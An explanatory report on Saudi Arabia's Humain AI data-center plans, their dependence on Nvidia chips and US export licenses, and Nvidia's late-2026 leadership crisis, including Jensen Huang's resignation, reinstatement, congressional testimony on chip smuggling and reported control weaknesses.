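# Saudi Arabia's data-center plans and the 2026 crisis at Nvidia

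## Saudi Arabia's plan and why it depends on Nvidia

Saudi Arabia is building large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), most of them through Humain, a company the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. The government wants computing power for Saudi ministries and industries, and more to rent to companies abroad as a source of income besides oil. Most of the plan depends on chips from Nvidia, the California company that dominates the market for AI processors. Nvidia can't ship its advanced chips to Saudi Arabia without an export license, which is permission from a US government department to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad, often with conditions.

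Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, according to Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026). On 18 November, Hancock (2026) asked in Fortune what the turmoil meant for the Gulf, in an article titled *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

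### What an AI data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that do work for people elsewhere, along with the power and cooling systems that keep them running. An ordinary data center stores files, runs websites and handles payments. In an AI data center, most of the computers train AI models or run them for users, and GPUs (graphics processing units, or AI chips) do most of that work.

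Engineers first designed GPUs to draw computer graphics, which requires doing the same small calculation for millions of points at once. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, requires similar work because it multiplies and adds very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few complicated jobs quickly, while a GPU does thousands of simple ones at the same time, which suits AI far better. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and the trained model still needs GPUs every time someone asks it a question.

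Nvidia calls such a site an "AI factory". Marc Domenech, a regional vice president at the company, explained the term in Arab News' *AI factories will power Saudi Arabia’s next phase of digital transformation* (2026), saying that older facilities store, process and distribute information, while the new ones generate intelligence at scale. His explanation is a sales pitch, but such a site does resemble a factory in that it takes in electricity and produces something the owner can sell.

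Builders and investors state the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, or in gigawatts (GW), with 1 GW equal to 1,000 MW. Power is a steadier measure than the number of chips, because chips differ so much from one generation to the next that a count means little without knowing which chips they are. Power is also the hard limit on what a site can run. A site with a 100 MW connection can run at most 100 MW of equipment, and a bigger connection can take years to get.

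Hancock reported that in October 2026 Humain announced plans with Nvidia for around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW of computing capacity. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, roughly what an electric kettle would draw if it ran continuously. The chip itself uses only part of that power; the rest presumably goes to the other processors around it, the network and perhaps the cooling. For its first deal with Humain, in May 2025, NVIDIA (2025) projected up to 500 MW for "several hundred thousand" GPUs. If that means at least 300,000, the power per GPU would be less than 1.7 kilowatts. Either the two companies were counting differently in 2025 or they were being optimistic.

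### Humain and the business beyond oil

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, manages around $900 billion of state money, partly to build up industries other than oil. The fund announced the launch of Humain on 12 May 2025, in an email that FTI Consulting distributed on its behalf (OMalia, 2025, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*). Under the announced plan, Humain would provide next-generation data centers, cloud services, AI models (including a large language model for Arabic) and products built on those models. It would also coordinate the kingdom's various data center projects and buy the hardware. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the fund and Humain. The launch came in the week of President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia, and the Nvidia deal followed a day later.

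PIF used to own all of Humain. It now holds 51%, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, holds the other 49%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026).

Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive since it started, has worked more in telecoms than in AI research. According to the Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin*, Amin worked at the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, then ran the mobile business of the Japanese group Rakuten and launched a company there that sold network software to other operators, before moving to Aramco Digital, an Aramco subsidiary. One Giant Leap's *Tareq Amin* divides Humain's work under Amin into four layers: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. Humain has launched an Arabic model called ALAM, a laptop and an operating system. But Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*,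 thought its biggest effect might come from the infrastructure layer, where it builds data centers and leases them to cloud companies and AI developers.

A country may want data centers on its own soil, rather than renting computing from Amazon or Microsoft, partly for control. Its government may not want health records or ministry files on machines under another country's law, and it may worry that a foreign provider could cut it off. It may also want models that suit its language and politics. Humain designed ALAM to handle Arabic better than its competitors do and, Kahn noted, to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. Nvidia markets this idea as "sovereign AI". In NVIDIA's *Saudi Arabia to Become a Global AI Leader With Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2025), Huang said that AI, like electricity and the internet, is infrastructure every nation needs. He had a commercial interest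 in this view because Nvidia sells the chips, but Saudi officials seem to agree. Elizabeth Dent, writing in the Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* on 19 November 2026, described the kingdom as seeking control over every layer of the technology.

The other reason is money. Saudi Arabia has a lot of energy, but electricity is awkward to sell to distant countries, and computing is easier to export. A data center near Riyadh can use local power to process a request from a customer in Asia and send the answer back over a fiber-optic cable. Dent pointed out that the kingdom has desert land, cheap energy and capital, and Kahn added abundant sunshine and easy permits. Kahn reported that, on that basis, Saudi Arabia believes it can serve AI software for 30% less than it would cost in the United States.

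The 30% saving is the kingdom's own estimate. Chips usually cost more than the building and the electricity, and there is no obvious reason a Saudi buyer would get them for less than an American one, so the saving would have to come from everything else. Cheap power and quick construction help, but they seem unlikely to save 30%.

Humain nevertheless wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, which Kahn reckoned would put it third, behind the United States and China. In September, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gave the plan as 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. It also cited official Saudi data that put all the kingdom's data centers, including ordinary ones, at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. The 2030 target is about four times that 2026 total. By November the 2030 figure had become 3 GW, according to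 *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Humain may have raised its target, or the two numbers may count different things, since the smaller is for "computing capacity" and the larger for "data centre capacity". Both are ambitions, so they don't show how much is under construction.

The two motives don't fit together perfectly. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 MW in the October 2026 plan are for a single US customer, whom Humain did not name. Serving that customer is good business, but it doesn't provide computing for Saudi ministries. And a data center on Saudi soil gives the kingdom control over the building and considerable say over the data inside, but no control over whether the next shipment of chips arrives.

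### Why Nvidia is hard to replace

Humain can't simply buy GPUs from whichever supplier is cheapest that month, because Nvidia's product is closer to a complete computing system than an interchangeable part. The first phase of the May 2025 deal was a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, connected by Nvidia's InfiniBand networking. Humain also agreed to deploy Omniverse, Nvidia's software for simulating things such as factories and robots.

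The network between GPUs matters because the largest models don't fit on one GPU. Engineers spread the work over thousands of them, and during training those GPUs have to exchange results repeatedly before any of them can continue. If the network is slow, very expensive chips sit idle. InfiniBand is a type of high-speed connection suited to this traffic, and Nvidia has owned its leading supplier, Mellanox, since 2020. A buyer who wants another company's GPUs therefore has to rethink the wiring too, and often the racks and cooling.

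Software is another reason the plan depends on Nvidia. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform the company introduced in the 2000s, and researchers have written AI code for it ever since. Programmers have to adapt that code to run it on a rival's chip, and until they retune it, a chip that looks just as fast on paper may be slower in use. Switching is easier than it was. Popular AI toolkits now work with several makes of chip, and Google trains its own models on processors it designed. But a company that leases computing to others has to offer chips that its customers' code already runs on, and very often those are Nvidia's. The May 2025 deal also included training in Nvidia's fields for thousands of Saudi citizens and developers, which will presumably increase the reliance on Nvidia.

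Nvidia has also brought Humain a customer. In November 2025 Humain agreed to build a 500 MW data center with Nvidia chips for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Kahn reported that Huang told investors at the time that Nvidia's close partnership with Musk and xAI had allowed it to bring that opportunity to Saudi Arabia. Another chipmaker might eventually match Nvidia's hardware, but it would have more trouble matching its introductions, which depended more on Huang personally than the chips did.

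Humain has alternatives to Nvidia. It has signed a deal with AMD, Nvidia's chief rival, for 500 MW over five years, which is nominally as big as its original deal with Nvidia. It has also signed deals with the chip designers Qualcomm and Groq. All three companies are American, however, so switching to them would make Humain less dependent on Nvidia but do little to reduce its dependence on the US government.

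### What Fortune reported

In Fortune on 18 November, Hancock wrote that Gulf countries had tied their AI plans to Nvidia and would be vulnerable to any dramatic change in its strategy. This applied to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with its planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, as much as to Saudi Arabia. But the analysts Hancock spoke to did not expect Nvidia to abandon its existing contracts. The more immediate concern for Gulf governments was that the upheaval might make the US government slower to approve further chip exports. Members of Congress were already using the scandal to press for tighter controls.

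The scandal in California about a suspected Chinese spy close to Nvidia's chief executive can affect a shipment to Riyadh because US officials worry about diversion, in which controlled chips, or access to them, pass to a buyer who is barred from having them. The scandal draws attention to every route by which that might happen, including the Gulf. Dent argued that Chinese companies could gain access to American technology there through a contractor or a cloud customer, without acquiring a restricted chip and possibly without the data center's owner knowing. Saudi Arabia works with both Chinese and American technology companies. Kahn had noted a year earlier that Aramco was open about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and Aramco now owns nearly half of Humain.

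The UAE has some protection that Saudi Arabia lacks. Washington upgraded its export status in 2026, and G42, the Emirati counterpart of Humain, can buy advanced chips without a license until 2027 unless it changes its structure. Hancock reported in September that Saudi Arabia did not yet have that status. Humain therefore had more to lose than G42 if licensing officials were nervous, and Huang's return to his job does not by itself end concerns about China.

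### From an order to a working data center

A Saudi data center needs an order for chips, a license to export them, a site, power, money and a customer. Humain can work on several of these at once, but if one is missing the others are of little use.

The order is an agreement with Nvidia about what it will supply, which can range from a statement of intent to a binding contract. The license comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies the export rules. The quantities ordered and licensed can differ widely. On 19 November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and within hours the Commerce Department authorized the export of up to 35,000 to it, about 6% of that number. At the power per GPU in the October 2026 plan, 600,000 GPUs would need nearly 1.9 GW, all of Humain's earlier target for 2030.

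After chips are licensed, Nvidia still has to deliver them to Saudi Arabia, and somebody has to install them and switch them on. Companies tend to announce the biggest number available, so it helps to check whether a Saudi figure refers to something announced, licensed, contracted, delivered or running.

Humain also needs buildings to house the chips. In October 2026 it invited bids for a 100 MW center in Riyadh, with an option to expand it to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the contract at $1 billion. The center still has to be built, and it will need a power supply that can carry its full load around the clock. In November, Humain and the Saudi infrastructure fund Infra signed financing deals worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). That would not cover the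 estimated cost of the Riyadh contract.

Lenders will want to know who will pay for the computing. They usually look for an offtake agreement, in which a customer promises to buy a set amount of a data center's capacity. Without one, Humain could have its chips, license and power and still lose money, because GPUs lose value as newer generations come out, even when they sit unused.

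## Huang's resignation and return at Nvidia

The scandal centers on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them into China, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026). Megaspeed has said it conducted "lawful business".

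Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of having links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Neither the accusation against her nor the suspicion about Megaspeed is proven.

### Megaspeed and the routes to China

US export rules restrict the sale of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that lawmakers fear diversion through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and through remote use. Unlike smuggling, remote use doesn't leave a computer missing from a data center. A cloud company could in principle be used for either purpose, and Humain wants to be in the same business as Megaspeed.

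Huang put Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars", according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the scandal broke. Huang testified that the company put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, that he learned of this only afterwards, and that he didn't know the reason, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling. If so, Nvidia's reason for cutting off a customer worth billions must have come from somewhere else. Site visits are also a limited test, because they can show that computers are in their racks that day but not who is using them remotely.

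The relationship matters for export controls if it gave anyone influence over Nvidia's sales or access to its secrets. Huang told Congress that he and Alice Huang had a business relationship as well as an intimate one, and that it never crossed his mind that she was a spy. He said she had not lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to press President Trump to allow sales of advanced chips to China. That is only his account, though he gave it under oath.

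Huang first said he didn't believe she had ever been alone with his devices. When pressed, he said he believed he had fallen asleep in a room in Shanghai in 2024 while she and his devices were there. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published on the night of the interview, summarized this as her having "had unmonitored access" to a phone and a computer holding sensitive Nvidia information. Three days later, the committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) stated that she "could have had access", which is closer to what he said.

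Stanciuc also reported that Huang believed he held a US security clearance during the affair but could not name its type or the agency that granted it. Huang did not recall telling the government about his contact with Alice Huang.

### Eleven days out of the job

Reports about Huang's relationships were circulating by early November. Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation on 8 November and hired outside lawyers to run it, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. House committees were acting at about the same time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang had 27 days to prepare for his 1 December interview, which would put its request around 4 November.

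Huang resigned on 12 November. Colette Kress, the longtime chief financial officer, immediately became interim chief executive and kept her existing job, while Harvey C. Jones chaired the board. Nvidia published its quarterly results on schedule on 17 November. On the call with analysts that day, Jones said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

After Huang resigned, Nolan reported a sharp sell-off in Nvidia's shares in the week of 16 November, which spread to other AI companies. Some investors worried that, without Huang, Nvidia might invest less in the companies around it or give them less support. Many people in the technology industry also campaigned for Huang. On 20 November Paul Graham, who founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake. Elon Musk also lobbied for Huang's return. Musk had an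 interest in the outcome, since xAI depends on Nvidia's chips and Huang had helped to arrange xAI's data center deal with Humain.

According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. On 22 November, Trump called for Huang to return. The next morning, six days after Jones had ruled out Huang's return, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and director. Kress went back to being only chief financial officer, and Jones remained chair.

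Nolan reported that the shares rose 29% just before trading opened on 23 November and were up roughly 34% by midday. The rally lifted the S&P 500 by 5%. A 34% rise cancels out an earlier fall of about 25%, because the rise starts from a lower price. Shareholders who held on through the crisis had therefore recovered their losses by midday only if the shares had fallen by no more than that.

The shares lost part of their recovery on 4 December, falling 7.8% the day after Huang testified in the Senate. A fall of that size from the midday price on 23 November would erase a little under a third of that day's gain.

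### The board's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Nvidia said the directors had met with Huang several times and were satisfied with his candor and his ability to lead. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", and on that basis were confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones said that Huang was the right person for the job and that the decision was the best one for stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

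Trump's reasons were mostly economic. He wrote that the country needed Huang at Nvidia for the sake of the company and the American economy, and that the government had no reason to believe his return posed any risk. He also took credit for the decision, saying he had "convinced" the board.

Corporate governance experts were much more critical. In CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026), they argued that the reversal undermined the board's credibility and cast doubt on its willingness to enforce the company's rules. One saw a "lack of courage". Dan Ives, an investment analyst whom Nolan quoted, thought the board had no choice.

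Both could be right. The share price and their duty to stockholders gave the directors a strong reason to take Huang back. But they had asked lawyers to find out whether he had broken the law or company policy, and they reinstated him before they had the answer, which they could not infer from the share price.

The directors also could not treat the assurance about national security as an independent finding, though the officials may well have had good grounds for it. Huang testified that Vance told him by phone that the administration was willing to speak to the directors, and that he passed this offer on to them. By his account, officials could reassure them that he was not a security risk and had done nothing unlawful. The offer therefore reached the directors through the man whose conduct was in question, and it came from an administration whose president openly wanted him back. US authorities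 were also still investigating Megaspeed at the time.

The board had recently formed a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, to oversee Nvidia's compliance with trade rules. The company also began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position that will report to a board committee. Nvidia said the investigation of Huang would continue to its conclusion and that he would cooperate.

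None of this makes Nvidia less dependent on Huang. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, pressed Huang on his roughly 60 direct reports and the absence of a succession plan. He answered that Nvidia prefers to develop a pool of possible successors for the board to choose from when the time comes. In November the board had a capable replacement in place but still reversed itself within two weeks.

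### What Huang said about smuggled chips

On 1 December, Huang testified under oath for about 11 hours in a closed session before the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China. On 3 December, he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. The House committees released a lightly redacted 253-page transcript of the closed session on 4 December.

Huang did not confess to smuggling, although some of the coverage gave that impression. The headline of AFP's *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) can be read as reporting a confession, and Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, wrote outright that Huang had admitted his company smuggled chips. According to the committee's summary, which is unfriendly to him, Huang said he had seen reports that smuggling had occurred and did not deny it. He called it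 a "complex problem".

That was still a real change from 2025, when Huang, not under oath, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The committees asked him several times whether he stood by that statement, and he wouldn't say, pointing instead to Nvidia's compliance procedures. Curi (2026) reported in *Willful blindness* that a leading House Republican told Axios Huang had "recanted". The chairmen's release of 4 December, which places the exchange on pages 14 to 16 of the transcript, describes it as an admission that there is evidence of smuggling.

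Two days later, he spoke more plainly in the Senate, telling the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

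His wording points to how he explains the problem. Nvidia's chips go into computers that other companies assemble, and those computers then go to data centers and cloud services. Huang told the House committees that there are "too many points of leakages" along the way. This is a fair description of the supply chain, and it also happens to place the leaks outside Nvidia. It doesn't settle how much Nvidia knew, or should have known, about where the computers were going. On that, Huang had little to offer. The committee listed several things about Megaspeed that he did not know or recall:

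- how many chips Nvidia sold to it
- whether it had subsidiaries
- what checks Nvidia made on it or on Alice Huang
- why Nvidia stopped selling to it

He said repeatedly that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. Congress questioned Teter the same week.

The chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes, and accused Huang of "willful blindness". The count proves less than it seems to, because a careful witness under oath avoids guessing, and 11 hours of questions leave room for repetition. The chairmen also had a reason to stress the count, since they used the release to urge Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. But it is odd for a chief executive not to know why his company dropped a customer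 that had spent billions, especially after that customer became the center of a scandal about him.

Huang said it would be good for America to sell Blackwell chips to China. He would also sell to the Chinese company Alibaba if the law allowed it, even if Alibaba might use the chips for facial recognition of Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in western China. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he also accepted the need to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules. In these answers, he leaves it to the government to decide where the chips may go.

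Huang named Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who oversees export controls, as his main contacts in the administration. He exchanged text messages with both but could not recall whether he had deleted any. House members also asked about Nvidia's $25 million donation toward Trump's White House ballroom. A month after the donation, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip, which is older than Blackwell, to China. Huang said the donation and the decision were unrelated.

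### The "material weaknesses"

On the day the transcript came out, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that its quarterly report would be late. The company had announced its results on 17 November but had not filed the full report, known as a 10-Q, which contains the detailed accounts and a discussion of risks. Nvidia normally files the 10-Q on the day it announces results. As recently as 1 December, Kress had told a technology conference that she still expected the report to be on time.

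Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing because it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting. Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as rules on who must approve a sale and who must be told about a conflict of interest. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error could reach the published accounts undetected. Nvidia said it had found no such errors in its past financial statements as a result of these weaknesses, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

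Nvidia disclosed that senior managers "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and did not report their relationships as its policies required (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). It also disclosed that staff had received earlier reports about a former executive officer, but that the outcomes did not reach the right people and the policy didn't specify when they should.

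An undisclosed relationship can be an accounting problem. If an executive is close to somebody at a customer or supplier, the company needs to know, because the relationship could affect prices, credit or whether a sale happens. Accountants can't check for a conflict that nobody has told them about. The company also relies on its top managers to vouch for its accounts, so their honesty is one of the controls.

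Investors can no longer rely on Nvidia's January assessment of its controls or on the examination of them by its auditor, PwC. "The material weakness was expected," Olga Usvyatsky said in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Nvidia plans to file the delayed 10-Q within the five extra days the rules allow.

The disclosure also strengthens the governance experts' case. Eleven days after the board said it was satisfied with Huang's candor, the company reported that senior managers had failed to make required disclosures about their relationships. AFP's *Nvidia admits control failures as Trump defends Huang* (2026) linked the failures to Huang's own undisclosed relationships. Trump defended him again the same day.

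Nvidia said it was reevaluating "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules, after spending the week insisting that it complied with export controls. It gave no sign of having found a violation. The review has little to do with the affair, but it may be the most important item for a foreign buyer of Nvidia's chips.

### The investigations open on 6 December

On 6 December, several bodies were still investigating different matters involving Nvidia, Huang or Megaspeed. The board had extended its inquiry to Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees and to Ajay Puri, the former head of worldwide field operations, who had a relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer. Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips, so it is in the part of the supply chain where Huang says the leaks occur.

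| Who is investigating | What they are examining | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of Nvidia's independent directors | Whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang broke US law or company policy; his relationships with employees; Puri; possible breaches of export controls | Open since 8 November (Dina) |
| Nvidia itself | Whether certain shipments in Taiwan complied with US rules, and any effect on the accounts | Disclosed on 4 December (Bomey) |
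| The SEC | Whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, in a civil inquiry | The Wall Street Journal had reported it by 23 November (Nolan) |
| US and Singaporean authorities | Whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China | Under way (Reuters) |
| The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China | Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, chip smuggling and Huang's conduct | Transcript released on 4 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee) |
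| The Senate Banking Committee | Smuggling, export controls and Huang's return | Wants to question Lutnick on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman) |

The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick doesn't appear voluntarily. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, also wants Nvidia's directors subpoenaed. Lutnick's testimony may matter more to Humain than the directors', because his department licenses the export of Humain's chips.

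## What Saudi Arabia has ordered from Nvidia

Humain and Nvidia have announced three large plans for chips: up to 500 MW in May 2025, up to 600,000 chips in November 2025 and up to 84 MW in October 2026. Humain appears to have given a figure for only 1.1 MW of running Nvidia capacity, enough for fewer than 500 chips. Part of the gap is because the two larger plans run to 2028 and 2030, but much of what the companies announced was never an order in the ordinary sense. The plans also overlap, so nobody has promised their combined total.

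### The 18,000 chips of May 2025

In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain presented the 500 MW as a five-year projection, without a price or delivery schedule. They were more specific about the first phase, the supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips. A GB300 system combines Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Grace, Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, with connections so fast that software can treat the rack almost as one GPU. The 18,000 GPUs would fill exactly 250 racks, which suggests that the figure was based on a specific machine design. The number for the full five years, "several hundred thousand", is much less precise.

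*AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, described the 18,000 chips as an order, with deployment to begin in 2026. Any such order was conditional, because in August 2025 Humain had local approval to buy the chips but still needed approval from the US government, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said at the time that the company was still procuring chips for its first two data centers, which it hoped to open in the second quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026*, 2025).

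### Up to 600,000 chips, in two countries

On 19 November 2025, Humain announced that it planned to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over the next three years (HUMAIN, 2025). This is the largest chip count in any of the Saudi announcements, but it is a ceiling, so Humain could buy a tenth of that number and still be consistent with the announcement.

The plan also covers data centers in the United States, and Humain did not say how many chips would go to each country. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* called the American part a key change from May. Chips that stay in the United States don't need an export license, so the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorized that week apply only to the Saudi part of the plan. If half of the 600,000 chips were for American sites, those 35,000 would be about 12% of the Saudi part, compared with 6% of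 the whole plan.

Humain's partner on the American side is Global AI, a New York company that builds data centers. Two weeks after the announcement, Global AI (2025) reported that its first GB300 racks had reached its New York site. It isn't clear whether Humain counts those racks toward the 600,000.

Humain also might not run all the chips itself. In the same release, it described a plan for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a dedicated "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Humain did not make clear whether these were part of the 600,000 or additional. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) describes the zone as having a mixture of GB300s and Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs.

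In September 2026, the Saudi communications ministry announced that AWS and Humain would make up to 50 MW available in the AI Zone by 2028, again with both Nvidia and Trainium chips (MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026)). At the power per chip in Humain's latest Nvidia deal, 50 MW would power only 15,000 to 21,000 Nvidia GPUs, even if AWS installed no Trainium chips. That is at most about a seventh of 150,000. The 50 MW may be only a first stage, but the three-year plan also ends in 2028, which leaves little time for a second.

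The 600,000 can't be added to the several hundred thousand from May, because Middle East AI News described the November plan as a revision of the earlier one, and the 18,000 GB300s appear in both. In November, Humain named xAI as its partner for launching "the first cluster announced earlier this year", so this was the same supercomputer, now with a customer.

### The 84 MW deal of October 2026

The deal that Humain announced on 22 October 2026 is much smaller, but it has model names, quantities and dates. The breakdown comes from The National, by way of EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026):

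- 14 MW of HGX B300 systems, about 6,000 GPUs, with deployment starting in the fourth quarter of 2026
- 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems for an unnamed US customer, with a target of June 2027
- 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems for Humain's own cloud service, with a target of July or August 2027

The two Vera Rubin projects total about 21,000 GPUs. If both use the same equipment, about 15,000 would be for the American customer and 6,000 for Humain's cloud.

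The HGX B300 belongs to the same Blackwell Ultra generation as the GB300, but it is a board with eight GPUs that goes into a fairly conventional server. The 6,000 chips would therefore need about 750 servers. This design suits a cloud company with many customers who each want a few GPUs, while the GB300 racks in the 2025 deal make more sense for training a very large model. The 14 MW order is therefore probably not a delayed, renamed version of the 18,000-chip supercomputer.

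Vera Rubin is Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. In *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, Mitchell (2026) reported in July that racks were already running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU rental company CoreWeave. If the dates hold, Humain's racks would follow about a year later, which is fairly soon for a company founded in 2025.

Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements and deployment plans, so 70 of the 84 MW were not firm when Humain announced them. Humain mentioned no such condition for the B300 phase, so it may have already signed for that phase. It gave no contract value or financing terms for any part of the deal.

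Humain also did not say whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets. On 1 September, it had 1.1 MW of Nvidia capacity running in its cloud and planned to reach 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. Adding the 14 MW of B300 systems and the 20 MW of Vera Rubin for Humain's cloud to that 1.1 MW gives exactly 35.1 MW. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It suggests that 34 of the 84 MW were already in Humain's plans seven weeks earlier, and that only the US customer's 50 MW was new in October.

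The 84 MW probably counts toward the older, larger targets too. It would be strange for Humain to announce capacity beyond the 600,000 chips when it has given dates for so few of them. Humain would need an average of 200,000 chips a year to reach 600,000 in three years. The October deal would bring 27,000 by August 2027, leaving Humain and its partners about 15 months to install most of the rest.

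### Converting chips into megawatts

Some of these plans are stated in chips and others in megawatts, so comparing them requires a figure for power per chip. The October deal gives both chips and megawatts for each generation, which works out to 2.3 kilowatts per B300 and 3.3 per Vera Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) lists 27,500 GPUs and 140 MW for a Vera Rubin site in Japan that Nvidia is building with a company called Noetra.

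| Project | GPUs | Power | Power per GPU | 600,000 GPUs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, B300 | About 6,000 | 14 MW | 2.3 kW | 1.4 GW |
| Humain, Vera Rubin | About 21,000 | 70 MW | 3.3 kW | 2.0 GW |
| Noetra, Vera Rubin | 27,500 | 140 MW | 5.1 kW | 3.1 GW |

At Humain's rates, 600,000 chips would need between 1.4 and 2 GW. The upper end is more realistic, because a company buying until late 2028 will mostly be buying Vera Rubin or newer chips. These estimates are imprecise because Humain rounded its chip counts, but rounding can't explain the difference between 1.4 GW and 500 MW. The November 2025 plan called for several times as much power as the May plan, even though "several hundred thousand" and "600,000" sound similar.

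All of these rates are well above the power rating of the chip. A Blackwell Ultra GPU draws at most about 1.1 to 1.4 kilowatts, depending on the version. The rest of the 2.3 kilowatts goes to the equipment around it. GPUs need ordinary processors to prepare their work and feed them data, and the Japanese site will have one Vera processor for every two Rubin GPUs. They also need network cards, switches and storage. Mitchell reported that a Vera Rubin rack system combines seven kinds of chip, including the GPU. More power is lost as heat when equipment converts the high-voltage supply to the low voltage that chips use.

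Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it use electricity too. They use more when the air outside is hot, which is a disadvantage in Riyadh. Operators also usually keep some power in reserve so that the site doesn't hit its limit when every chip is busy at once.

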